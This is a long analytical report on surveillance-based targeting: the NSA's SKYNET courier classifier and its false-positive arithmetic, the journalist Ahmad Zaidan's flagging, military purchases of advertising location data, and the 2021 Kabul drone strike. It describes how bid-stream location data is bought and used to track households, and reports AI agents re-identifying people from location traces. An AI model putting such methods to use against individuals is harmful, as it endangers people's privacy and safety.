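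| Real couriers among the 55 million | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4% | 50% |

If Pakistan had 1,000 al-Qaeda couriers, nine out of ten flagged phones would belong to people who weren't couriers, even at the lower false-positive rate. Al-Qaeda would need 8,800 couriers in the country for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers.

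Precision is low because couriers are rare, not because the test is weak. At the better setting, the program's likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 0.008%, or 6,250, compared with 90 in the invented town described earlier. But if there are 1,000 couriers, the prior odds that a given phone belongs to one are about 1 to 55,000. Multiplying those odds by 6,250 gives about 1 to 9. To reach even odds, an analyst would need another piece of evidence, independent of the first, with a likelihood ratio of about 9.

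Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, compare SKYNET with a spam filter. They argue that a filter that wrongly discarded only 0.008% of genuine emails would be exceptionally good, but that the same error rate is far from good when the result may be a defamatory accusation or a death.

Hosni and Vulpiani write that the program may have wrongly labeled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. The arithmetic is correct for the weaker version of the model, but the NSA did not report putting 99,000 phones, or 4,400, on any list. Its analysts ranked all 55 million and described the top 500. If the agency looked only at those 500, it could have been wrong about 500 people at most, and precision is usually higher near the top of a ranked list.

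### How little seven couriers can establish

All of this arithmetic takes the measured error rates at face value. They rest on a very small test.

Because there were only seven couriers, a "50% miss rate" means that the program found three or four of them, or that the analysts estimated a point in between. In effect, they set the threshold near the middle courier's score and counted how many of the 100,000 random phones scored higher. There were 180 with the original training data and 8 with the extra phones. The 0.008% rate therefore depends on the scores of one or two couriers, and a different seven might have made it several times higher or lower.

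Even if the threshold is correct, the error rates are uncertain. Eight false alarms in 100,000 phones is consistent with a true rate of 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval), or about 1,900 to 8,700 people across 55 million phones. Recall, the share of couriers the program finds, is much less certain. Finding three or four couriers out of seven is consistent with a long-run recall as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

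One error probably made the program look worse than it was. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 phones would contain about two of them, and the program would flag one. So perhaps one of the eight false alarms was a real courier. This would barely change the total, but it shows that the figure is based on very few cases.

Other likely errors would make the program look more accurate than it was. The seven known couriers had already been identified, so they may have been more careless than the others. The test would also have been easier if an intelligence report named a second phone that belonged to one of the seven, because the program could have trained on that phone and then "found" the hidden one. The analysts did not say whether they had checked for this.

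### "46x improvement over random"

The analysts had no list of real couriers to check the full search of Pakistan against, so they counted how many of the top-scoring phones were already under surveillance. A random 100 phones would include 0.13 such phones on average, and the program's top 100 included 6. The analysts called this a "46x improvement over random performance," which in advertising terms is a lift of 46. The top 500 included 21 such phones, a lift of about 33. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track."

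The program was picking up something, since chance alone would almost never put six surveilled phones in the top 100. But 94 of those 100 phones, and 479 of the top 500, were not under surveillance, and the NSA did not report who owned them. Some may have belonged to the unnoticed couriers the search was meant to find, and others to truck drivers or traders. The analysts wrote only that many had "interesting travel patterns," which is why the program had picked them.

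Being under surveillance also does not make someone a courier. If the expected rate of 0.13 per 100 phones held across all 55 million, the agency was already watching roughly 70,000 phones in Pakistan, and a group that large must include many kinds of people. One tasked phone on the published slide was labeled "Sikh Extremist." The Intercept reported that some of the others belonged to people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and some to members of Pakistan's own intelligence service.

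Two kinds of circularity may have raised the count. If analysts had put phones under surveillance because their owners traveled between certain cities, a program that searches for that kind of travel would find them again. The number of tasked phones in the top 100 rose from 1 to 6 after the analysts trained the program on phones that appear in intelligence reports about couriers, and such phones are likely to be under surveillance already. If the analysts left the training phones in the search of the 55 million, some of the six could be phones the program had already learned to recognize. The NSA's account does not make clear whether the analysts removed them.

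### Was it a tool for killing?

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published an article on the NSA briefing with a headline suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights abuses. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* repeats his technical objections that the agency had very few known terrorists with which to train and test the program, and that the results were worthless if it had tested the program on the same records it used for training.

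The hold-one-out test partly answers the second objection, because the program was never trained on the courier used to test it. But Ball's point may still apply to the ordinary phones. The analysts trained the forest on 100,000 random phones as examples of non-couriers and measured false alarms on a set of 100,000, but they did not state whether these were the same phones. If they were, the forest had already been trained to classify each of them as a non-courier, and the false-positive rate among the other 55 million could be much higher than 0.008%.

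Ball also objected to using such scores in decisions about life and death. He told Ars Technica that classification is inherently probabilistic, and contrasted that with the standard of proof for condemning someone to death. George Danezis, a professor of security at University College London, said that even the 0.18% rate would label thousands of innocent people as terrorists, according to Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*.

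Martin Robbins, replying to Ars Technica in the Guardian, did not think the method was especially bad. *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016) summarizes his view of it as a fairly normal approach to sifting data. His main objection was to the claim that it had killed anyone. He argued that the briefing described an experiment and that no evidence connected its results to a kill list. He also argued that couriers were more useful as leads than as targets, because an undisturbed courier may reveal where a leader is hiding.

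The documents mostly support Robbins. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much work remained, and the bin Laden case shows how useful a living courier was to the CIA. But the travel briefing makes it harder to treat all of SKYNET as an experiment. It describes a working system that drew on five organizations within and around the NSA, and it includes a report on suspicious phones that had traveled between Peshawar and Lahore in the first days of November 2011. It lists the courier-finding models alongside simpler rules that look for frequent handset swapping, phones that only receive calls, and overnight trips. It also provides for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which deserved attention.

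Robbins also gave a different estimate of the number of people wrongly flagged, about 15,000. He used the same false-positive rate of 0.008% but applied it to a larger population. Pakistan had about 182 million inhabitants, according to SiliconANGLE (2016), and 0.008% of them is about 14,600. The NSA scored 55 million phones, which gives 4,400. Neither figure is an exact count of people, since one person may use several SIM cards and a family may share a phone.

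Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* takes a position between the two men. It says the US probably did not choose targets using SKYNET alone, and that analysts more likely combined metadata with other intelligence. In that case, errors could enter the process early and go unnoticed through several later decisions. The article adds that even a correct flag would not by itself have made the phone's owner a lawful target, because membership in a suspect network is not enough.

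How much weight officials gave to a high score is unknown. Michael Hayden's remark about killing people based on metadata, which critics often quote alongside the SKYNET briefings, doesn't establish this.

### Ahmad Zaidan

As an example of the program's success, the analysts reported that the highest-scoring phone that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. Their slide described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera." Zaidan was the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. He had interviewed bin Laden in person more than once, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son and received several of bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast.

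Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he added that he had never hidden, since he published every interview and lived openly in Islamabad. The writer Peter Bergen, who had known him for more than a decade and had himself interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called him a first-class journalist. The Committee to Protect Journalists said the NSA's data appeared to reflect a reporter's normal contact with sources (CPJ, 2015).

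On this account, he is a clear example of a false positive. The program looked for people who traveled and used their phones as couriers did, and a reporter covering militants did much the same for his work.

Hosni and Vulpiani argue that SKYNET's flagging of Zaidan was not utterly wrong, because whether it was wrong depends on what "linked" to al-Qaeda means. He had links to the group in the sense that he knew its leaders, but this doesn't mean that he shared its aims or worked for it. Bin Laden warned in a May 2010 letter, which US forces found in his compound after his death, that journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan," might be under surveillance without knowing it, and that someone might have hidden a tracking chip in their belongings. If the NSA wanted phones that might lead it to bin Laden, Zaidan's was a reasonable one to flag, but treating the flag as proof of membership would have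 been a serious mistake.

The analysts treated Zaidan's score as confirmation. Their slide included his number in a US terrorism watch list, so the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. If officials had listed him because of his contacts with militants, the score and the file were not independent evidence, since both followed from his work, like the shopkeeper's calls and customers in the earlier example. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain why he was on the list.

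Zaidan said of the label, "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you." In 2017 he sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on its kill list. A federal judge in Washington dismissed his claim the following year. She accepted for the purposes of the case that he was a journalist and had appeared in the SKYNET documents, but she found it speculative to infer that he was on a kill list. He had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the US had attacked. The ruling fits Robbins's argument, but a plaintiff could hardly have produced such evidence when the government kept both lists secret.

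On August 15, 2025, the Syrian presidency announced Zaidan's appointment as media adviser to President Ahmed al-Sharaa, whom Zaidan says he interviewed when al-Sharaa led the Nusra Front, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. Jordan Daily describes Zaidan as long associated with Islamist circles and reports that analysts saw the appointment as a possible overture to the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. Within weeks, he had called on the Brotherhood in Syria to dissolve itself. He still held the post a year later, when he toured the state news agency (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch*). His government job in 2025 is not evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda in 2012.

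### Why more indicators can mean more false alerts

Zaidan's job explains why he matched the couriers. Many other people will match a list of suspicious signs by coincidence, and their number grows quickly as the list gets longer, at a rate Pollanen (2025) calculates in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*.

Suppose an agency checks everyone against 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places or calls at particular times, and flags anybody who matches at least 15. If an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, innocent people will match five on average, and some will match many more. About 0.023% will match at least 15, so the agency will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people, and about 12,400 among 55 million. The threshold seems very cautious because an innocent person's chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance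 is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the agency accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and there are about 7 × 10³² different sets of 15.

The result also depends heavily on the amount of data. If the agency doubles the list to 2,000 indicators and keeps the threshold at 15, an innocent person matches ten on average, and the chance of a false alert rises to about 8%. The agency would then flag more than 83,000 people in the same city. It can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but it will also miss more of the people it is looking for. Pollanen's calculation covers only the innocent, so it gives the expected number of false alerts but not their share of all alerts.

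SKYNET's random forest used 80 features and learned which combinations mattered instead of counting matches, so Pollanen's numbers do not carry over to it. They fit the rules in the travel briefing better, where an analyst might search for phones that show several suspicious signs from a long list. Even there, Pollanen's model may be too generous, since it treats matches as independent. Someone who often drives between Peshawar and Lahore is also likely to make overnight trips and connect to many towers.

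Pollanen also considers groups whose work or neighborhood doubles their chance of matching each indicator. A person in such a group has the same expected number of matches as someone checked against a list twice as long. In the example with 1,000 indicators, that raises the chance of a false alert from 0.023% to about 8%, a roughly 370-fold increase. These groups include reporters who interview militants and people who live along the roads that couriers use.

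## Locomotive and VISR: advertising location data bought for special operations

The NSA's SKYNET program scored phones using call records from Pakistan's phone companies. It shared a method with advertising, but perhaps nothing else. Four years later, a contractor showed Pentagon officials a map of phones made from records his company had bought from an advertising firm. His program, Locomotive, relied entirely on advertising data. Analysts used it to follow phones on a map, and no published account mentions scoring.

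*How the Pentagon Learned to Use Targeted Ads to Find Its Targets* (Tau, 2024), an excerpt from Byron Tau's book *Means of Control*, tells the program's history. Tau's main source is Mike Yeagley, the contractor whose search for safe houses was described earlier, and he also quotes staff of the company that built the program. Yeagley and the staff had reasons to make the program sound impressive, but they also told Tau about cases they never solved.

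### From the ad exchanges to Aleppo

Yeagley came from marketing, where he linked data sets to advertising IDs to record how people behaved. In 2015 he joined PlaceIQ, a company that analyzed phone locations from mobile ad exchanges. The CIA's venture capital arm, In-Q-Tel, had invested in PlaceIQ because the agency wanted to run the company's software on its own records, for example to detect when two people were trying to hide that they were traveling together.

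Yeagley realized that the government might want the data too. An agency could buy it in an ordinary transaction, and it came with fewer restrictions than secret intercepts. Before Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, spy agencies could sometimes collect advertisers' data by tapping cables, but the growing use of encryption had since made that harder.

PlaceIQ would sell the government software but not data. So in 2016 Yeagley moved to PlanetRisk, a small contractor in Northern Virginia that assessed the dangers of different places for companies, taking some government research money with him. PlanetRisk tried samples from several brokers and settled on UberMedia, an advertising company unrelated to the taxi firm Uber. UberMedia had access to several ad exchanges, so it could save the locations in bid requests and sell them. Most exchanges prohibited this but could do little to stop it. At its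 peak, UberMedia collected about 200,000 bid requests a second.

Yeagley told UberMedia that the data was for work with a humanitarian organization, but the client was a defense contractor doing research for the Pentagon. Some UberMedia employees suspected this, and its chief executive learned the truth later. The phones' owners can hardly have agreed to this use of their location data when the company selling it had been told it was for something else.

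PlanetRisk's first test was Aleppo, the Syrian city that government forces and US-backed rebels were fighting over. The team doubted that a war zone would produce much advertising data, but UberMedia's records for December 2015 contained 168,786 mobile devices in the city, which PlanetRisk could use to track refugees around the world. People under siege were still using apps that carried advertising. The count does not show what share of the city's residents the devices represented, how often each device appeared, or how accurate its recorded positions were.

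### What Locomotive showed

PlanetRisk built the first version of Locomotive, named for "location" and "motive," in 2016. At least two Pentagon research offices paid for the demonstration, which cost about $600,000. For a few hundred thousand dollars a month, UberMedia offered PlanetRisk data on every phone in the world that it could collect from. It usually updated the data about once a day, though some positions were only 15 to 30 minutes old.

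The demonstration impressed officials. One of them stopped it halfway through and insisted on moving to a room secured for classified information. A PlanetRisk employee present could not see why, since the company had only licensed data that marketers already used. Officials later asked PlanetRisk to keep the program quiet so that the military could use the data with little public awareness. The team had also found American special operations troops in the data, at an unannounced base in Syria, so any other buyer could find them too.

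Locomotive's best-known result came from a data set on Russia, in which the team found phones that went everywhere President Vladimir Putin did. It concluded that the phones belonged to drivers, guards and aides, because Russian security would not have let Putin carry one. The team could compare its conclusion with known events because a president's travels are partly public. That check is not available for people in hiding.

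PlanetRisk wanted to charge for software that displayed the data, while Yeagley wanted to sell the government raw data for a flat fee and let agencies analyze it. He left for a contractor called Aelius Exploitation Technologies and took his relationship with UberMedia with him. There he worked to turn Locomotive into a program for Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which oversees the force that killed Osama bin Laden. The program was renamed VISR, for Virtual Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance. According to Tau, agencies across the US intelligence community shared it as a tool for generating leads.

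Because the agencies bought raw data, they drew their own conclusions from it. No one has published a count of how often those conclusions were wrong, and any count that exists is in government files.

### Finding a person through other people's phones

Yeagley's safe-house example uses the same reasoning as the Putin case. Analysts follow the phones of a man's family and driver from a known safe house to a new address, and infer that he has moved too.

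The inference starts from much better odds than SKYNET's did, because these analysts followed a handful of phones from a single house, while the NSA looked for perhaps a thousand couriers among 55 million phones. But the phones show only where the household is, so someone still has to judge whether the man is with it.

Suppose the analysts think there is an even chance that he still lives with his family. As an invented example, say the family has a 20% chance of moving in a given month if it is hiding him and a 5% chance if it is not. When the phones move, the likelihood ratio is 20% / 5% = 4, so the probability that he is at the new address rises from 50% to 80%. If the analysts were only 90% sure that the old address was a safe house, the probability falls to about 72%. In the remaining cases, they may be following a family with no connection to him.

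Extra phones add less evidence when their owners travel together. A mother and three children in one car leave four traces of a single journey. The driver's phone is stronger evidence, because he would be less likely to stay the night if the family were visiting relatives.

Because the phones belong to the target's wife, children and driver, evidence that he is at an address is also evidence that they are there. That may be useful to know for a raid, but in an air strike it means that the people whose presence is best established are mostly not targets.

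Yeagley told AdExchanger that an agency might have spent many millions on satellites and informants without finding such houses. He did not say how many houses the method found or how many turned out to be ordinary homes.

### The aid worker and the traveler to North Korea

PlanetRisk noticed one device that moved back and forth between Syria and the West. This was worrying because the Islamic State (ISIS) was then recruiting Westerners, training them and sending some home to carry out attacks. The team then found that the device had been at United Nations facilities and a refugee camp, where ISIS fighters were unlikely to spend time, and concluded that it probably belonged to an aid worker.

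SKYNET made the same kind of error when it flagged Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist. In both cases, someone's job required travel that analysts associated with a militant. Here the analysts corrected themselves using only more records of the same phone. If the phone had been off, or no app had reported its position during the visits to the camp, they would have seen the trips to Syria without the evidence for an innocent explanation. Nobody appears to have confirmed the second conclusion either, though it is much more likely than the first.

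Another phone kept traveling between the United States and North Korea. On Sundays it was at a Korean church in the United States, and its owner seemed to work at a General Electric factory, whose technology North Korea might want. The owner could have been a spy, a missionary or someone with relatives in the North, and some of the location data could have been wrong. PlanetRisk considered telling the intelligence agencies or General Electric but decided there was little it could do. Its staff also did not want the tool to become widely known. According to Tau, they never found out why the phone made those trips.

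In the North Korean case, secrecy made it harder to check a suspicion. An advertiser who targets the wrong person finds out when that person doesn't buy. PlanetRisk could have checked its suspicion about the traveler only by giving the case to someone who could ask questions, and that might have exposed Locomotive.

### How accurate and complete the records are

Researchers who study traffic, cities and epidemics use the same kind of data, and several have measured its gaps. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) examines phone location data from several sources in one country, including Facebook and a dataset drawn from many apps. Each source left out different groups and had its worst gaps in different places. In the data from many apps, coverage was most distorted in areas with less internet access, phone use, income and education. A correction that works for one source or region may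 therefore fail for another. PlanetRisk had tried several brokers before choosing UberMedia, and each would probably have given it a somewhat different picture of Aleppo.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied a commercial product similar to VISR in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026). The study reports that much of the data traded for digital marketing is inaccurate, especially location data, and that the industry admits this. When a phone's GPS position is unavailable, brokers may estimate its city from its internet address. These estimates are particularly poor for phones. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, compared estimates from four providers with more than 37,000 measurements in 175 countries and found errors more than ten times as large on mobile networks as on fixed ones.

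Citizen Lab adds that an agency looking for one known device can still follow it even if 90% of the records are flawed, as long as that device is in the data. This applies to surveillance, where an analyst can wait for a better record. An attack, however, depends on the phone's position at a particular time and on the phone still being with the person who usually carries it.

Some phones also produce far more records than others. Den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, studied GPS data from smartphones in ten large US cities and found that records could be distributed more unequally among users than wealth is. The number of records per user depended strongly on wealth, ethnicity and education, but differently in each city. An analyst who searches such data for suspicious routines will mostly examine the people who leave the most records.

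A phone's location record for a single day is usually incomplete. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference*, examined about 25 million device-days (one phone on one day) from Boston in January and February 2020. They divided each day into 48 half-hour slots and applied three tests of completeness.

| Test | Half-hour slots with at least one record | Longest gap allowed | Records needed | Device-days that passed |
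|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 40 of 48 | 40 minutes | 300 | 1.1% |
| Middle | 20 of 48 | 2 hours | 100 | 17% |
| Loosest | 10 of 48 | 8 hours | 20 | 31% |

More than two-thirds of the device-days failed even the loosest test, which allows a phone to go unrecorded for a whole working day. Wu and colleagues also deleted parts of nearly complete records and counted how many of the day's stops they could still detect. The error in that count shrank by about 1.2 stops when the phone was visible in ten more half-hour slots.

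How much sparse data limits military work depends on the question. A single record can show that a phone was at an address, so sparse data may still lead to a safe house. Reconstructing someone's pattern of life requires data from most of the day, and the missing hours may contain the explanation, as the aid worker's case suggests. The data is weakest as proof that nobody is present. Only about one Boston resident in eleven appeared in it, so a house with no phones in the data could easily be full of people.

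Wu and colleagues also found that a larger share of residents appeared in the data in the neighborhoods with the most college graduates than in the least educated ones (11% against 7%), but only a third as many of their days passed the strictest test. The researchers suggest that people in the more educated neighborhoods may manage their apps' permissions more carefully. If so, people who take precautions leave thinner records, and someone hiding from an army has more reason than most to take precautions.

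Older figures from the advertising trade are worse. Foursquare, a location data company, reported that nearly 80% of the location data in its bid stream was inaccurate, and a competitor, Skyhook Wireless, put the figure for ad auctions at about 90%, according to AdExchanger. Both companies sold their own location services and benefited when buyers distrusted auction data. The figures are also years old, but they describe the same source that UberMedia drew on. According to MarTech's *Study: smartphone location only accurate to within 93 feet*, PlaceIQ, Yeagley's former employer, found that without help from other technology, such as beacons, a phone's location was accurate only to within about 93 feet (28 meters), which can be several doors away on a street of narrow houses.

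None of these studies measured a war zone. Damaged networks and power cuts would probably leave fewer records there, though records still existed in Aleppo.

Yeagley thinks the data has lost value. In the interview, soon after Tau's book appeared in 2024, he said that privacy rules from Apple and others had reduced the data's volume and affected its accuracy, particularly in rich countries. He called this typical of government programs, each of which "works well until it doesn't." He said large volumes remained, but expected the data to become less useful as adversaries learned about it. Citizen Lab agrees that Apple's restrictions had an effect, but says Google's had much less, and that brokers now concentrate on apps that need a location to work, such as weather and dating apps. In a later interview with the journalist Jack Poulson, who published the recording, Yeagley predicted that collection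 would shift from code hidden in obscure apps to major brands gathering data from their own customers.

### Locate X and the question of strikes

Locomotive and VISR served special operations forces, but a military unit with its own armed drones also bought location data. In March 2021, Joseph Cox reported in *Military Unit That Conducts Drone Strikes Bought Location Data From Ordinary Apps* that the 132d Wing of the Iowa Air National Guard had paid just over $35,000 for a one-year subscription to Locate X, a tool for geofence searches. Its maker, Babel Street, got the data from another contractor, Venntel, which combined data from 80,000 apps, according to an internal Department of Homeland Security document. A former Venntel employee told Cox's publication that a search of one house might return only three or four phones, few enough to try to identify their owners.

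The wing replaced its fighter jets with drones in 2014, and it flies the MQ-9 Reaper, which carries missiles. A spokesperson confirmed the purchase and said it would support "our federal mission requirements overseas," but declined to explain how. Techdirt's *Iowa Air Guard Unit Involved In Overseas Drone Strikes* argued that it was "not irresponsible to assume" that the unit had used the data to carry out strikes. That is possible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Reapers also fly surveillance missions, and the wing includes an intelligence group that produces analysis, so the spokesperson's answer is consistent with any of these uses.

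A later contract comes closer to an explicit link. In May 2023 the Air Force hired SafeGraph, one of the brokers whose data PlanetRisk had sampled, for a project called "Improving AFCENT and 9AF Targeting Cycle and Decisions," according to 404 Media's *Broker That Sold Abortion Clinic Data Contracted with Air Force for ‘Targeting’*. AFCENT is the air component of US Central Command, whose area includes Iran, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The purpose was targeting, but it is less clear what data the Air Force received. The contract refers to "geospatial data," which could include phone movements or mean only a list of buildings and businesses. Such a list would help staff find targets and avoid hitting places like clinics.

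Other parts of the armed forces bought similar products. Citizen Lab found that the Office of Naval Intelligence bought Webloc in 2021 and an Army command for space and missile defense bought it in 2022. A document for the Navy contract describes combining advertising data with records from phone companies to "enhance target identification and tracking," though in the surveillance business "target" may mean only a person someone is watching. The Navy also bought "global" data through an advertising firm owned by a military contractor, according to 404 Media's *The Navy Bought ‘Global’ Surveillance Data Through Adtech Company*. The Army sponsored an unclassified experiment in which researchers used purchased phone data to monitor foreign drone test sites, embassies and a Kremlin building, according to Mississippi State University's *The Wall Street Journal Features Center for Cyber Innovation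 Research*.

The public record shows that the US military bought advertising location data and that agencies used it to generate leads, but no document or named official has connected it to a particular strike. AdExchanger comes closest in an interview with Yeagley, which introduces him as an early promoter of using such data on targets, "as in drone targets, not audience targets." That wording is AdExchanger's, and Yeagley's only operational example in the interview is the search for safe houses.

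The lack of a documented strike is weak evidence that none took place, because JSOC carries out raids and strikes in secret. A lead from VISR would also come early. By the time anyone approved an attack, analysts would normally have added drone video or intercepted calls, and the file might cite only those. If the VISR lead was wrong, analysts would have to catch the error from the later evidence.

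### Who may buy the data

The public argument over these purchases has been almost entirely about Americans. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military, told Congress that it was paying another agency to buy smartphone location data. The data was global, and the vendor did not mark which records were American. According to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*, the DIA moved the points located in the United States to a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, oversight office and senior leaders. They received approval five times in two and a half years. Tau identifies the tool they used as VISR.

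CyberScoop reported that the DIA did not say how often it had searched for people who were not US citizens. Those are the searches that matter for strikes abroad, and neither the separate database nor the special approvals applied to them. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023), by a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes a declassified report to the Director of National Intelligence, which concluded that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it.

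The legal dispute is about the scope of *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. The DIA argues that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, defended the purchases at a hearing in March 2026. He said that if others can buy the data and it helps the FBI find a child molester or a cartel leader, the FBI should buy it too. He compared it to trash left at the curb, which police may search without a warrant. One weakness in the comparison is that people know when they are putting out the trash, but few know that a weather app is sending their location to an auction.

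Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, argues instead that the government should not buy data it would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain, and he supports a bill to prohibit this. At the hearing he asked the DIA's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, whether the agency was still buying Americans' location data. Adams said only that its purchases followed the law. In a separate letter, Wyden had published a senior Pentagon official's acknowledgment that defense agencies bought commercial data, including locations from US phones (Wyden). Wyden (2026) and members of both parties have since argued that Pentagon spending helped this industry grow, even as adversaries used the industry's products against American troops.

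Regulators have acted more readily against brokers than against the agencies that buy from them. In May 2026 the FTC settled a case accusing Kochava, a marketing analytics company, of selling location data from hundreds of millions of devices, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the company from selling data connected with sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship and shelters, with a narrow exception for people who have consented and asked for a service that needs the data.

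The order does little to restrict military buyers. Its definition of precise location data leaves out data that federal agencies use for national security, and the sensitive places it covers are all inside the United States, so a mosque or hospital in Syria does not count. But Kochava's subsidiary must check that people consented to the collection of any location data its suppliers provide, and must stop selling any data for which it cannot confirm consent. This requirement has no exemption for national security. If other brokers followed the same rule, the military would have less data to buy.

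Artificial intelligence has made it cheaper to identify phone owners from location data. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated location traces built around the real home and work addresses of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. The agents named 18 of the 43 correctly and one wrongly, at an average cost of $2.24 per person. They relied on public sources such as registers and company websites, so they would probably do worse in countries with few of these.

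The prospect of this kind of analysis contributed to a break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The disagreement over surveillance centered on the analysis of bulk commercial data. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, that it had no interest in conducting it, and that a supplier should not restrict lawful uses of its product. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using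 Anthropic's technology.

The two sides disagree less than it appears about what should be forbidden, and more about what the law already forbids. Under the DIA's reading of *Carpenter*, buying Americans' locations in bulk is lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out analyzing them with AI. The Pentagon's view is that Congress and the courts should decide whether to change that, not a company through its terms of service. But the surveillance dispute concerned people in the United States. Anthropic said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so its exception for surveillance would not have covered a search of phones in Aleppo.

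## The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On August 29, 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Military analysts had followed the car for about eight hours and decided that Ahmadi was about to attack the city's airport for ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Ahmadi was an electrical engineer for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International (NEI), and had just driven home from work.

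No known evidence shows that commercial data or a scoring model played any part in the strike. The analysts relied on drone video, intercepted signals and informants. But they did much what a scoring model does, comparing a stranger's behavior with what they expected of an attacker. Outsiders later found out who the stranger was, which rarely happened after the strikes on unidentified people in Pakistan and Yemen.

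### A tip about a common car

Three days before the strike, during the American evacuation, a suicide bomber at an airport gate killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, later said in a briefing that officers at the airport received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He said that some of the reports conflicted, but that they repeatedly said ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla.

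Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan. If one car in ten in Kabul was a white Corolla (an invented figure), a perfectly reliable tip to look for a white Corolla would have made each one only ten times as likely to be the right car as before, and there would have been thousands of them.

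The military singled out Ahmadi's car because of where it stopped. Officers believed ISIS-K planners were using a compound, and the military was watching it with as many as six Reaper drones that morning. At 8:52 his white Corolla pulled up there. It was the home of Ahmadi's boss, who had phoned a few minutes earlier to ask him to collect a laptop. The boss's family said they had lived there for 40 years.

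The tip was good, and the next morning ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from the trunk of a white Toyota parked about 200 meters from the house. "We actually never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla," said Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021). McKenzie insisted in September that the compound was definitely linked to ISIS-K, but Just Security cites later reporting that the military still didn't know where the real ISIS-K compound was.

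### Eight hours of surveillance

McKenzie's briefing describes the day as the military saw it. New York Times reporters reconstructed the same day from security camera footage and interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also published their investigation, under the title *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*.

| Time | What analysts saw or concluded | What Ahmadi was doing |
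|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men get out at a suspected ISIS-K compound and receive a bag | Collecting his boss's laptop |
| 9:05–9:35 | The car picks up another man with a bag and drives to a second compound | Taking colleagues to NEI's office |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs; at about this time a report arrives that an ISIS-K cell leader is dropping off supplies | Leaving the office on an errand |
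| 12:11–1:27 p.m. | The car waits outside an office building | Apparently the visit to a police station where colleagues asked permission to give food to refugees |
| 2:00–3:47 | Men load the trunk with what look like explosives | Filling plastic containers with water to take home |
| 4:11–4:39 | The car drops off three men, one of them carrying a bag | Driving colleagues home |
| 4:51 | The car enters a walled courtyard, closer to the airport than it has been all day, and a man approaches it | Arriving home, where his cousin Naser greets him |
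| 4:53 | The missile hits the car | |

Ahmadi was bringing water home because deliveries to his neighborhood had stopped when the Afghan government collapsed.

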